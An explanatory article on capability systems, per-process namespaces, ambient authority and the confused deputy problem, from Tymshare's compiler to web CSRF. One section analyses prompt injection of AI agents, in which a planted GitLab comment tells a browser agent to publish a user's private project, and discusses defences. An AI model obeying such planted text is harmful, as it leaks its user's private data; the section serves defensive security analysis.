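# Capabilities and per-process namespaces as alternatives to user-level permissions

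## User accounts, permissions and ambient authority

Access control determines which running programs may use which files, network connections and other resources on a computer. Windows and Unix-like systems such as macOS and Linux base it on user accounts. Ordinarily, every program a person starts may do whatever that person's account may do. Capability systems and per-process namespaces instead start a program with no access and give it references to the particular resources its task needs. Researchers have designed such systems since 1966. The same choice now arises for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a shell or a mail service. An agent running on an ordinary account has the full access of whoever started it.

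### How Unix checks an access

The kernel is the core of an operating system and the only program that controls the hardware directly. Everything else runs as processes. A process is a running instance of a program, with its own memory and no direct access to the disk or the network. To read a file, it makes a system call, which is a request for the kernel to perform a specific operation. The kernel either performs the operation or returns an error. Each process also carries a user ID, a number that stands for an account. A new process inherits the user ID of the process that created it, so everything Bob starts after logging in normally carries Bob's user ID.

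Suppose Bob runs a text viewer to read the machine's message of the day, which Unix systems keep in `/etc/motd`. The viewer makes the system call `open("/etc/motd", O_RDONLY)`, where the second argument means "for reading only". The call's signature in the Linux manual's *open(2)* has room for a path, some flags and, for new files, a set of permissions. It has no room for a password, a ticket or any other evidence that the caller should have this file. The kernel has to get that from somewhere else, and the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* gives the procedure:

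1. The path begins with a slash, so the kernel starts at the process's root directory, usually the top of the whole file tree. Without the slash it would start at the process's current working directory.
2. The kernel checks that the process has search permission on the root directory and looks up `etc` there. If the permission is missing, the call fails with "Permission denied". If `etc` turns out to be a symbolic link, a file that merely points to another path, the kernel resolves that path before going on, and Linux gives up after 40 links.
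3. It repeats the check in `/etc` and looks up `motd`. A readable file inside a directory that the process may not search is therefore out of reach by that path.
4. It compares the process's user ID with that of the file's owner. Every file has nine permission bits: read, write and execute for the owner, the same three for a group of users, and the same three for everyone else. If the IDs match, the owner's bits apply. If they don't, but the process belongs to the file's group, the group's bits apply. Otherwise the last three do.
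5. If the read bit is on in whichever set applies, the call succeeds.

Only one set of bits applies, so an owner can be unable to read a file that everybody else can read. The number in step 4 is the *effective* user ID. *On the Security of UNIX* explains that a process also has a real user ID, and that the two can differ when a program file has its set-UID bit on, which makes the program run under the ID of the file's owner. On a traditional Unix system, user ID 0, the superuser, bypasses the checks. Linux divides the superuser's power into separate flags that it calls "capabilities". The name is unfortunate because these flags are exemptions from permission checks and have little to do with the capabilities of capability systems.

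A successful call returns a file descriptor to Bob's viewer. Void Linux's *open(2)* defines it as a small nonnegative integer, an index into the process's own table of open files. The viewer then reads the file by this number instead of by name, and the kernel does not check the permission bits again. The number is meaningful only within the process, so descriptor 3 in Bob's viewer and descriptor 3 in his mail program can refer to different files.

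### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) proposed the access matrix, a general model that almost every such scheme fits. It is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each resource, and each cell lists the kinds of access the subject has to the resource. A subject is the smallest unit of running code that can have its own access rights. On Unix, that unit is large because it includes all the processes with one user ID. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives a small example.

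| | `/etc/passwd` | `/u/markm/foo` | `/etc/motd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

In a real system most of the cells would be empty, so storing the whole table would waste space. The system can instead store each column with its resource, as an access control list (ACL). The ACL for `/etc/motd` would contain "Bob: read" and "Carol: read". The nine Unix bits are an ACL limited to three entries. To express this column with them, an administrator would put Bob and Carol in a group and turn on the read bit for that group alone. Windows allows longer lists, as do Unix systems with an ACL extension. A system can also store each row with its subject, which is one common way of introducing capabilities.

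The rows of the matrix need not be people, and Lampson's own subjects could be single processes. ACL systems nevertheless use accounts as subjects, and Miller and his co-authors explain convincingly why. A list stored with a file has to name its subjects, and somebody has to keep those names up to date. That is practical for the staff of a department, which changes a few times a year, but not for processes, which start and exit constantly. In 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no ACL system in which individual processes were separate subjects.

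### Who is protected from whom

Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides what goes into the cells for that file. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets system-wide rules that owners cannot relax, such as a rule that users cleared only to Secret may not read Top Secret documents. *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes a 2010 project to add capabilities to Unix. It says that discretionary control protects users from each other, while mandatory control enforces the policy of the people who run the system.

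They argue that neither suits an application that handles many kinds of material for one user. Their example is the web browser, which has to parse pages, scripts, images and video from many untrusted sources while having access to everything its user can open. If a malicious image takes over the browser through a bug, the permission check doesn't stop the attacker from reading the user's tax return, because it only compares user IDs, and these match. Programmers have used both kinds of control to restrain parts of a browser, but they needed a good deal of extra code to do it.

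As early as 1971, Lampson wrote that the original motive for protection was to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users, and that the reasons for it are just as strong if "user" is replaced with "program". Four years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder made this idea a design rule, the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main argument applies even without an attacker, because a program with few privileges does less damage when it goes wrong, and there are fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

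An ordinary desktop follows this rule poorly. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, gives the example of the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive mouse clicks and key presses, and perhaps save a game to a file the player chooses. But it runs with all of the player's access, so it could search the player's mail and sell what it found without breaking any of the operating system's rules. There would be no bug to fix in the usual sense, because the system would be working as specified.

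### Permission and authority

"Privilege" can mean either permission or authority, and Miller and Shapiro think it unclear which Saltzer and Schroeder intended. *Permission* is what a subject may do directly to a resource. *Authority* is every effect the subject can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it. In the table above, Bob has permission to read `/etc/motd` and Alice does not. If the system lets Bob send messages to Alice, he can send her the text each morning. Alice then has authority to read the file, though her cell in the table is still empty.

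One can read current permissions directly from the matrix. Authority also depends on how programs behave, which in general nobody can predict, so from the matrix alone one can answer only "no" or "maybe" to the question of whether Alice will ever learn what the file contains. The damage a program can do depends on its authority, which can be great even when its permissions are few. A program whose only permission is to send requests to a backup service can destroy the disk if that service will overwrite any file on demand, though the program looks almost harmless by the standard of least permission. Conversely, a service with permission to use a whole database can pass on one record at a time, so that its clients have far less authority over the database than the service's permission would allow.

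### Ambient authority

Another problem with `open()`, besides the amount of access it gives, is that it relies on ambient authority. Miller and colleagues define this as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", where the user is the program making the request. Their test is whether a subject must select which authority to use when it performs an access. A program calling `open()` has no way to do so. It supplies a name, the kernel looks up who is running the program, and the request succeeds or fails. They compare this to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone deemed worthy.

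Ambient authority and excessive authority are different faults, though they often occur together and are easily confused. A process under an account that owns a single file has very little authority, but all of it is ambient. If a program instead holds a separate key to every file on the disk and must choose one for each access, it has far too much authority, none of it ambient. Reducing an account's permissions helps only with the excess. A program running under that account still cannot specify which authority it is using to open a file, which becomes a serious problem when it works for several parties at once, as a compiler on a shared machine does.

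There is also a reason why excess tends to follow from ambience, and Miller and Shapiro show it with two commands that any Unix user might type. Both copy the contents of one file into another. Here is the usual one:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

The shell, the program that reads the user's commands, starts `cp` and passes it two strings, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt". The strings designate files but give no access to them, so `cp` has to open the files itself by calling `open()`. Since the user might have typed any two names, `cp` has to run with all of the user's access to the file system. As long as files are passed by name in this way, applying the principle of least privilege to `cp` can't reduce that access.

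The other command is:

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The shell handles `<` and `>` by opening `foo.txt` for reading and `bar.txt` for writing, then starts `cat` with those two file descriptors already in its table. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other without ever receiving either filename. On today's systems, `cat` still runs under the user's ID, so a tampered version could open other files. The copy would still work if `cat` had access to nothing except the two descriptors.

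Miller and Shapiro compare the second command to an ordinary function call, where the caller works out what the arguments refer to and passes the objects themselves to the function. They also observe that Unix has always contained both styles. It grants accounts permission to open files and grants processes file descriptors, but the manuals use the term "access control" only for the account permissions.

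The comparison makes `cat` look somewhat better than it is. `cp` can also copy a whole directory tree. To do so it must discover files as it goes, which two descriptors fixed in advance do not allow. A descriptor also grants slightly more authority than it seems to. Watson and colleagues note that even a read-only descriptor permits operations such as `fchmod`, which changes a file's permission bits. The shell still opens files by name with all the user's access, so the ambient authority has moved to the shell rather than gone away. This is still a real gain, because the user has to trust only the shell instead of every program it starts.

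### What user accounts do well

User-level permissions still do their original job of protecting users from one another. If Bob runs a malicious program on a shared university machine, it can ruin Bob's files, but it cannot read the ones Alice keeps private. An ACL is also stored with the file it protects, so the file's owner can see who has access by reading the list and revoke access by deleting an entry. If the same information were stored by rows, the owner would have to search the row of every subject on the system. User-level permissions also support accountability. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants access a *principal* and treat it as the unit of accountability, which makes sense when the principal is a person an administrator can contact.

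An administrator can also use accounts to separate programs, for example by giving a web server its own account so that a break-in there does not expose the mail. But this does not separate one run of a program from the next. Miller and colleagues note that usually only an administrator can create accounts, so an ordinary user usually cannot create a new one each time they open a document they do not trust.

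Capabilities and per-process namespaces can give a single run of a program its own access rights. A capability system gives a process unforgeable references to particular resources, and the process can affect only what it can reach through them. A per-process namespace gives a process, or a group of processes, a private table of names, so the process cannot name a file outside that table.

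## The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program that holds access from several parties and is tricked into using one party's access for another's purpose. The name comes from an incident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy describes it in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, and calls his account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The incident convinced him that capabilities, which he had already thought neat and tidy, were necessary.

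### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. A directory called SYSX held a compiler, which users started by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`. They could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler's maintainers wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record this in a statistics file with a hard-coded name, `(SYSX)STAT`. To let the compiler write there no matter who ran it, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own directory.

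SYSX also held the company's billing information, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open `(SYSX)BILL` for writing because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when its author wrote it. According to Hardy, it became wrong when the maintainers added the license, although to notice this they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. The attack rests on three premises:

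1. The compiler has access from two sources. Whoever runs it lends it their own access, and the license adds write access to SYSX.
2. A file name carries no access. Anyone can type `(SYSX)BILL`, whether or not they may write to that file.
3. When the compiler asks to open a file, the system agrees if either source of access is enough. The compiler has no way to indicate which one it means to use.

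So whoever supplies the file name can make the compiler use its license on any file in SYSX. The compiler was supposed to use the license for statistics and the user's access for debugging output, but its request to the system looked the same in both cases. Ambient authority allows this kind of misuse when a program works for two parties.

### Remedies without capabilities

Hardy considers rules the compiler could use to check the output file's name and rejects each one. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories in general, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse SYSX in particular, because that directory's name did not exist when the code was written, and some users had legitimate access to SYSX and might want their output there. A rule against `(SYSX)BILL` alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change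 the compiler whenever SYSX gained a new one.

Checking whether the *user* may write to the file would be better and gives the right answer for the billing file, but checking and opening are separate steps. On Unix, a user could pass the check with a harmless file and then swap it for a symbolic link to the billing file before the compiler opened it. The deputy also has to find out what its client may do. Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, objects to this in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread that Miller started in March 2026. He writes that in many situations a deputy that knows its client's permissions violates policy or even the law, citing HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy.

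Tymshare instead added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler select the user's access before opening the debugging file. A request for `(SYSX)BILL` would then correctly fail. A set-UID program on Unix can do much the same by switching its effective user ID back to the real one. Switching makes the third premise false, and it is enough for a compiler that has two sources of access and only files to protect, provided the programmer selects the right identity before opening each file. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two identities. The system also controlled access to things other than files, and Hardy saw no obvious way to extend the call to those. The rules for opening a file were already hard to follow, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s when he last wrote them down.

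The third remedy is a narrower directory. If the maintainers had moved the statistics file to its own directory and limited the license to that, the billing file would have been safe. A user could still have named `STAT` and overwritten the statistics, though, and Hardy points out that a solution without capabilities must protect this file too. In a simplified version by Miller and colleagues, the compiler has write access to `BILL` because it records charges there. Narrowing its access would not help in that case, because the compiler needs exactly the access that the user misuses. Karp goes further and says that least privilege has nothing to do with the confused deputy. He is right about the cause, but the narrower license would have limited the damage to the statistics, which Tymshare would surely have preferred to losing its billing file.

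### Passing a reference instead of a name

In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability to the output file. Each capability both identifies a file and permits writing to it, so the compiler needs no file names. It uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output.

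To repeat the attack, the user would have to pass a capability for writing to `(SYSX)BILL`, which the user does not have. The compiler still serves two parties, so the first premise holds, but the other two do not. What the user passes now carries access, and the compiler indicates which access it is using by choosing a reference. Unix can approximate this with the redirection that `cat` used earlier. If the compiler sent its debugging output to a file descriptor that the shell had opened, the shell would try to open the billing file with the user's access and fail before the compiler started.

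Hardy's account covers only the output file and the statistics. Compilers also read files that the source text mentions by name, and Matt Rice, in Miller's thread, thinks that names matter more for compilers than for most programs. The user could pass the compiler a reference to a directory, and the compiler could look up those names only there. The source text would still determine which files the compiler reads, but only from among those the user has supplied.

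References do not help a program that uses them carelessly. Miller and colleagues compare such a program to a person who tries every key on the ring to open a locked door. Suppose capabilities worked like keys, separate from the names of the things they open, and the compiler held a key to `BILL` for recording charges. If a user gave `BILL` as the name of the debugging file and the compiler tried its keys until one fitted, it would overwrite the bills just as before. To be safe, it would have to remember what each key is for. If users can specify a file only by passing a reference to it, they have no separate name to supply. A programmer can still bring the problem back by accepting names from clients and looking them up in a single table of all the references the program holds.

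There is also a limit that careful programming with references does not remove. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, a paper from 2016, give the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks that they know of. For every protected location in memory, one of two things must hold:

- the final content is the same whatever the attacker's code does, or
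- the attacker could have written that content there directly.

Rajani and colleagues then test capabilities against this definition in a small programming language. Hardy's attack fails because the attacker cannot obtain a reference to the billing file and so cannot pass one. Capabilities do not stop an attack on a web server that copies a visitor's text into a database the visitor may not write to, because the visitor chooses only the value and the server supplies the reference. Even a program that writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a flag the attacker sets, violates the definition. Rajani and colleagues call it *explicit* designation when the attacker supplies the reference, and *implicit* designation when the deputy already has it and the attacker influences what the deputy writes. Capabilities stop only explicit designation. Their proof that capabilities prevent every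 attack requires restrictions that keep references to protected locations out of privileged code, and they admit that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

The web server may not be a confused deputy under Karp's definition, "a confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else", because the server chose the database itself. Some influence is also legitimate, since a customer who submits a longer program should get a larger bill. The formal definition therefore lets a programmer exempt code that accepts such influence on purpose. The danger exists under either definition. Rajani and colleagues offer another defence, provenance tracking, in which the system labels each value according to the least trusted data that went into it and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. If the system also tracks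 how untrusted data affects which instructions run, it prevents every attack in their language without those restrictions, but it does more work while the program runs.

### Close's argument about three parties

Tyler Close's *ACLs don't* makes the more general claim that access control lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because the necessary information disappears when one party sends a message to another. Close says that two common attacks on websites, cross-site request forgery and clickjacking, exploit this flaw.

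Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* explains both attacks by treating the web browser as the deputy. A browser acts for its user, but it also follows instructions in the pages it displays. Suppose Bob has logged in to his mail site, which has given his browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies him in later requests. He then visits an attacker's page, which makes the browser send the mail site a request to delete his mail, and the browser attaches the cookie automatically. The site checks the cookie and Bob's permission to delete the mail, then carries out the request, which contains nothing to show whether Bob or the attacker composed it. In clickjacking, the attacker lays a transparent copy of the mail site's page over a game, so Bob's clicks on the game press the mail site's buttons.

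The usual defence against forged requests is to put an unguessable secret in the site's own forms and reject any request without it. Waterken points out that this secret carries the authority to make the request, and recommends putting secrets in page addresses too, so that an attacker cannot load the page containing the buttons.

Another response is to keep the information that Close says is lost. Java's designers tried this with stack inspection, which checks that every piece of code in the current chain of calls has permission for a sensitive operation. Untrusted code therefore cannot get the operation done simply by calling trusted code. Naumann and his co-authors point out that this method misses code that has finished, and so left the chain, but may have influenced what happens next. Checking the program's whole history closes this gap, but it can also stop authorised code merely because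 less trusted code ran earlier.

In 2009 Close argued to the group writing standards for web applications that looking at the chain of calls is useless when programs from several sources share a page, because the browser treats them all as one origin, roughly the site that served the page. Van Kesteren (2009) replied that such programs belong in sandboxed frames, which have separate origins and communicate only by messages. Frames separate the programs properly, but a program that receives a message containing a name still has to choose whose access to use on it, which is the same problem as in the compiler example.

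In an exchange that Close (2009) quotes, Ian Hickson did not see how Hardy's article applied and asked for a concrete example of an attack. The dispute continued over CORS, a standard that lets a website accept requests from pages on other sites. Close considered it a fact that CORS was vulnerable, because it used ambient authority among three parties. Hickson (2010) thought that deputies became confused only if developers misused CORS, for instance by sharing identifiers between sites without properly validating them. Hill (2011), co-chair of the group that later took over the standard, found that the debate had conflated several issues and that the design of CORS at the time dealt with many of them.

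Hickson is right that a careful site can avoid the attack. But the validation he asks for is the same kind of check as the compiler's name check, and it works only if the site knows which identifiers the sender is entitled to use. The access control list does not provide that knowledge, so Close's claim still holds for what the list can do alone. How many systems this rules out depends on what counts as an access control list. In the 2026 thread, Karp noted that some certificates list the permissions passed on and identify the resource, so a deputy can match permission to resource. Miller answered that those are capability systems, or close enough.

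### An AI agent as deputy

Prompt injection puts an AI agent in a similar position. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to summarise an issue, or problem report, on the code-hosting site GitLab. Suppose a stranger has added a comment there that tells the agent to open one of the user's private projects and post its contents publicly. If the agent obeys, GitLab grants its requests because they come from the user's account, which is allowed to read the project.

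This fits Karp's definition, because an outsider's text chooses the target and the agent uses the user's access to act on it. The browser is a closer parallel than the compiler, because Tymshare's attacker ran the compiler and gave it some of its access, while the stranger on GitLab contributes only text and the victim is the person running the agent.

References solve part of the problem. If the task is to comment on issue 745 that the work is done, Christodorescu and colleagues would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but give it no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. The stranger could then name the private project, but the agent would have no reference to it. The stranger could still influence what the agent writes in the comment box, which is implicit designation.

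The analogy fails when a task needs both references. If the user asks the agent to check issue 745 against the private project and reply, it must be able to read the project and write the comment. The stranger's text can then lead it to copy private project content into the comment, even though the user deliberately granted both references and no ambient authority is involved. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so its programmer knew the purpose of each write and lacked only a way to express it. An agent has no such separation, because the model reads the user's request and the stranger's comment together and uses both to choose each action and the reference for it. Labels on the references would help only when the model respected them, which is not guaranteed. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a guard correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised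 requests, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. They suspect that provable defences built on such a component may be impossible.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction it reads would not work either, because tool documentation consists largely of instructions, and an agent that finds that issue 745 depends on another issue may do well to summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish these cases from an attack by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but the origin is hard to establish in current agents. Provenance tracking therefore fits the agent's problem better than references alone. But the proof by Rajani and colleagues applies to a small programming language in which the system can follow every value, and nobody can yet follow a sentence through a language model like this. The tracking would have to happen outside the model, as in some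 of the defences for tool calls discussed later.

Real attacks show both kinds of failure. In a collection of eleven attacks, Christodorescu and colleagues classify a leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin as a violation of least privilege and secure information flow. They classify a prompt injection against ChatGPT Operator, a web-browsing agent, as a failure of information flow and of the human in the loop, but not of least privilege.

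Withholding references until a task needs them also fails to isolate tasks from each other. If the user's next request requires access to the private project, the model still has the stranger's comment in its context when it receives the new reference. Clearing the context between tasks removes the comment, but it also removes everything useful the agent had learned.

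## What a capability is

Passing the compiler a reference to its output file protects the billing file only if users cannot forge such references. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it in particular ways. *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an essay on the blog Habitat Chronicles, gives the example of a file with separate capabilities for reading, for writing and for both.

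### The capability list

The term dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for a supervisor, the counterpart of today's kernel. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter on the history of such systems, describes the supervisor as hypothetical but very influential. Each process has a pointer to a capability list, or C-list. An entry in the list names one object and specifies which operations the process may perform on it. On such a supervisor, the list for Tymshare's compiler might have looked like this:

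| Index | Object | Allowed operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the compiler's code | execute |
| 1 | the user's source text | read |
| 2 | the user's debugging file | read, write |
| 3 | the statistics file | read, write |

To write debugging output, the compiler gives the supervisor the index 2 and a position in the file. The supervisor finds entry 2 in the compiler's list, checks that it allows writing, and performs the write. The compiler can supply any number, but the number only selects an entry from its own list, and an index with no entry, such as 9, causes an error. The billing file is not in the list, so no index refers to it. Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, compares the index to a Unix file descriptor.

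Any process can create a subordinate process, which starts with an empty C-list. The creator then copies in entries from its own list and can reduce the operations each copy allows. A new Unix process, by contrast, normally starts with all the permissions of its creator's account.

People still need names for their files, so the design includes directories that pair text names with capabilities. When a user logs in, the supervisor starts a process with a capability for that user's root directory, and looking up a name there copies the matching capability into the C-list. A process normally needs a capability for a directory to look anything up in it, but the LINK operation takes any user's name and returns a capability for that user's root directory, which the process can use only for entries marked as free. Every process can therefore reach whatever any user has marked as free, even if nobody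 passed it a reference. Stricter capability systems leave out operations like LINK.

### Four ways to obtain a capability

In an object-capability system, references are the only way to affect anything, and a program can pass them only along references it already holds. Miller calls each participant an object. An object combines code with references to other objects, so it is both a subject and a resource. It can be as large as a process or as small as a counter inside a program. An object called Bob can come to hold a reference to an object called Carol in four ways:

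1. *Initial conditions.* Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
2. *Creation.* Bob creates Carol and at that moment has the only reference to it.
3. *Endowment.* Alice, which holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob with that reference built in.
4. *Introduction.* Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message containing the one to Carol.

The first references come from the system. For instance, an operating system might wrap the disk in a privileged object and give the first program a reference to it.

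Suppose that five objects exist and that the only references are Alice → Bob, Alice → Carol and Dave → Erin. Three things then happen:

| Event | References added |
|---|---|
| Alice sends Bob a message containing its reference to Carol | Bob → Carol |
| Bob creates Frank and endows it with the reference to Carol | Bob → Frank, Frank → Carol |
| Dave creates Grace | Dave → Grace |

Frank can never reach Erin. At the start, no reference connects Alice's group with Dave's. An object can introduce two others only if it holds references to both, so all three are already in the same group. A new object joins its creator's group and brings no references from outside it. So no event can create the first link between the groups, whatever code the objects run. Miller puts this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If Alice also held a reference to Dave, the groups could become connected, but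 only if Alice's code used that reference to connect them. Someone worried about Frank could then examine Alice's code without reading Frank's.

References can travel against the direction of the arrows. Bob has no reference to Alice but can still send Alice references when answering a question. In Miller's model, a question and its answer are separate messages. Alice creates an object to receive the answer and includes a reference to it in the question, and Bob can put references of its own in the reply. For a safe upper limit on who might reach whom, an auditor should therefore ignore the direction of the arrows.

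The rules do not restrict plain data. No object needs permission to use the number 7. A private key is also a number, so if Bob can work out somebody's key, the rules do not prevent him from using it.

### The equivalence claim

An ACL is a column of the access matrix and a C-list is a row. All the columns together hold the same cells as all the rows, so a program could convert either set into the other without losing anything. Many students and researchers have concluded that ACLs and capabilities are formally equivalent, a belief Miller and colleagues call the Equivalence Myth. To show that experts believed it too, they cite David Wagner, who agreed to go on record as having thought the two roughly equivalent in expressiveness until one of the group convinced him otherwise.

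Their main reply is that the matrix shows who has access now, but not who may change that access. Lampson did propose rules for changing the cells, but most people remember only the table. Miller adds that Lampson himself pointed out, in the same paper, several differences in protection between the two kinds of system.

An ACL system and an object-capability system can both start from the matrix in the first section, where Bob may read `/etc/motd` and Alice may not. In a typical ACL system, Bob cannot give Alice access, because only someone with permission to edit the file's list can add an entry. The file's owner can add Alice even if the two have never communicated. In an object-capability system, Bob can give Alice access by sending her a reference to the file, provided that Bob already has a reference to her. The file's creator also needs a reference to Alice to give her access.

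The matrix also does not show which way the references point. An ACL points from the file to its subjects, so a subject needs a separate name for the file. An entry in a C-list points from the subject to the file, so it can both designate the file and give access to it, as in Hardy's remedy for the compiler.

### Four models and seven properties

Miller and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the word "capability", which people use for quite different things. They compare four models:

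- *ACLs as columns* stores the matrix by resource.
- *Capabilities as rows* stores the matrix by subject.
- *Capabilities as keys* gives each subject keys that nobody can forge but any holder can copy. To open a door, the subject chooses a door and a key.
- *Object capabilities* uses references that follow the rules above.

Seven properties distinguish these models from one another and from some systems in actual use. "Unspecified" means that the model leaves the matter open.

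| Property | ACLs as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Designating a resource always conveys the authority to use it | no (impossible) | unspecified (possible) | no | yes |
| B. Subjects can create new subjects | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| C. Each subject manages its own list of authorities | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
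| D. A subject must select which authority to use | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Resources are also subjects | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| F. A subject can pass authority only to subjects it has access to | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| G. New resources can come into existence | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The owner of a key uses it by unlocking a door and grants access by giving someone a copy, so using access and granting it are separate kinds of action. Nothing limits who may receive the copy. Objects, however, do both by sending messages. Alice can give Bob a reference to an intermediary that forwards only some requests to Carol, which requires property E, and she can give that reference only to objects she can reach, which is property F. Revocation depends on property E and confinement on property F, so it is natural for someone who thinks of capabilities as keys to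 conclude that they allow neither.

The table supports the conclusion about ACLs more strongly in some rows than in others. Only property A is logically impossible for ACLs. The entries for B and C describe the systems that Miller and colleagues knew in 2003, but someone could build an ACL system that gives each process its own identity. The "no" for property D under capabilities as rows is also too strong. Miller and colleagues argue that A implies D, because a subject that designates a resource also selects the authority. The table allows a row-based system to have A, so it should allow the same system to have D.

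They also argue that object capabilities are the "true" capability model, because all the major capability systems they know of work this way. This is a reasonable way to define the word, but the keys model is not just a misunderstanding, since some systems do use capabilities that behave like keys, especially between machines.

### What remains of the claim

Both kinds of system can record any given matrix, and each can imitate some of what the other does. On a capability system, for example, a programmer can write an object that keeps a list of users and forwards requests only from those on it. Whether the two are equivalent depends on how much the imitation has to preserve. It may be enough that a programmer can implement one scheme with the other. A stricter test also requires that questions about the future, such as whether Alice could ever obtain access to a particular file, have the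 same answers in both. Chander, Dean and Mitchell formally compared the two in 2001, but Miller and colleagues object that the model in that comparison closest to object capabilities lets subjects pass capabilities to anyone, as with keys.

The rules for changing the matrix also affect whether an algorithm can determine if a subject might eventually gain a certain permission. In the 1970s, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that for some sets of rules no algorithm can always do this. According to Miller, people often misread this as a result about every access control system, although researchers have proved the question decidable for at least three. In the take-grant model, which is a set of capability rules, an algorithm can decide whether a right can reach a given subject in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if programs can create any number of new objects. The static matrix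 doesn't show these differences, so the equivalence claim holds only for how permissions are stored.

### Kernel tables and tagged memory

The rules for obtaining references don't work if a program can fabricate one. Operating systems usually prevent this by keeping the references in a table that only the kernel can write to, such as a C-list. An early time-sharing system on MIT's PDP-1 computer kept the table in each process's own memory but stopped the program from reading or changing that part of it. A design from the University of Chicago put capabilities in separate registers and memory segments. It never gave users data access to a capability segment, because they could then have written their own capabilities.

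This method assumes that the kernel is correct. A bug that lets a process write to kernel memory lets it give itself any capability, and every other process loses its protection. The kernel must also handle every use of a reference, which is too slow for the many small objects inside a program. An unforgeable table alone is also not enough to make an object-capability system. Miller and colleagues describe Unix file descriptors as "nearly, but not quite" object capabilities. A process can send a descriptor to another process over a Unix socket, but an ACL controls access to the socket, so the ACL determines how far descriptors can spread.

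Tagged memory lets programs store capabilities among ordinary data. The hardware keeps an extra bit, the tag, for each memory location that can hold a capability. An ordinary write to the location clears the tag, and only special instructions that derive one capability from another can leave it set. A program can write the same bits as a capability, but the processor will not accept them without the tag. Programs can therefore use capabilities for individual pieces of memory without calling the kernel.

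The designers of the processor and of anything else that can write to memory, such as a disk controller, have to get this right. When the operating system moves memory to disk, it has to save the tags too, and the code that restores them could create false ones. A tag shows only that a capability is genuine. If a program releases memory and the system reuses it for something else, an old capability still gives access to that memory unless the system finds and disables the capability first.

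### Memory-safe languages

A programming language can prevent forgery inside a single process if it has no operation for turning a number into a reference. A C++ program can convert any integer into a pointer and use it as an address. Java has no such operation, but Miller explains that it still falls short of the object-capability model because its static variables belong to a class as a whole, and any code with access to the class can use them. Frank could store a reference in such a variable and Erin could read it, which would connect the two although nobody had introduced them.

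Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, therefore requires every static variable to be constant and to contain only data that can never change. JavaScript has a similar problem with built-in objects. Arrays, for instance, normally get their methods from one shared object, and any script on a page can replace those methods for the other scripts. Hardened JavaScript freezes the shared objects and runs untrusted code in compartments, where the code can use only the global names that the host program has supplied. E, a language that Miller helped design, follows the object-capability rules from the start.

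Microsoft's experimental operating system Midori used a safe language for the whole system. Duffy, who worked on it, writes that a program received a `File` object as an argument instead of calling `open` with a name. Midori also banned mutable static variables, and it had no global function for reading the time, so a program that needed the time had to obtain a `Clock` object. The compiler could often reject a forbidden operation before the program ran.

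Midori's developers found that object-oriented programming offered a way around such restrictions. A program might ask for a `File` and receive a `CloudFile`, which is a `File` with additional functions. By converting the reference back to the more specific type, the program could call functions that the giver had not meant to share. The team severely restricted such conversions. They also set up decoy systems for attackers, and as far as they knew, nobody broke into any of them. Duffy acknowledges that this is weak evidence, since Midori was little used outside the project and they "didn't get a chance to prove it at scale".

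Formal proof can supply some of the missing evidence. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017) presents a logic for proving that an object's private state is safe from unknown code. Such a proof relies on the language working as defined, so a bug in the compiler or runtime, or a C library that the program calls, can still allow forgery.

### Secret and signed strings

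None of these methods works on a computer that belongs to someone else, who may have changed its kernel, hardware or language. A reference sent there has to be a string of bits, and the simplest safe one contains a secret. The distributed operating system Amoeba used such strings in the 1980s, and E uses them between machines. When the process that hosts Carol first sends out a reference to Carol, it chooses a random number to represent that object. Miller calls this a Swiss number, after the popular idea that anyone who knows the number of a Swiss bank account can use the account.

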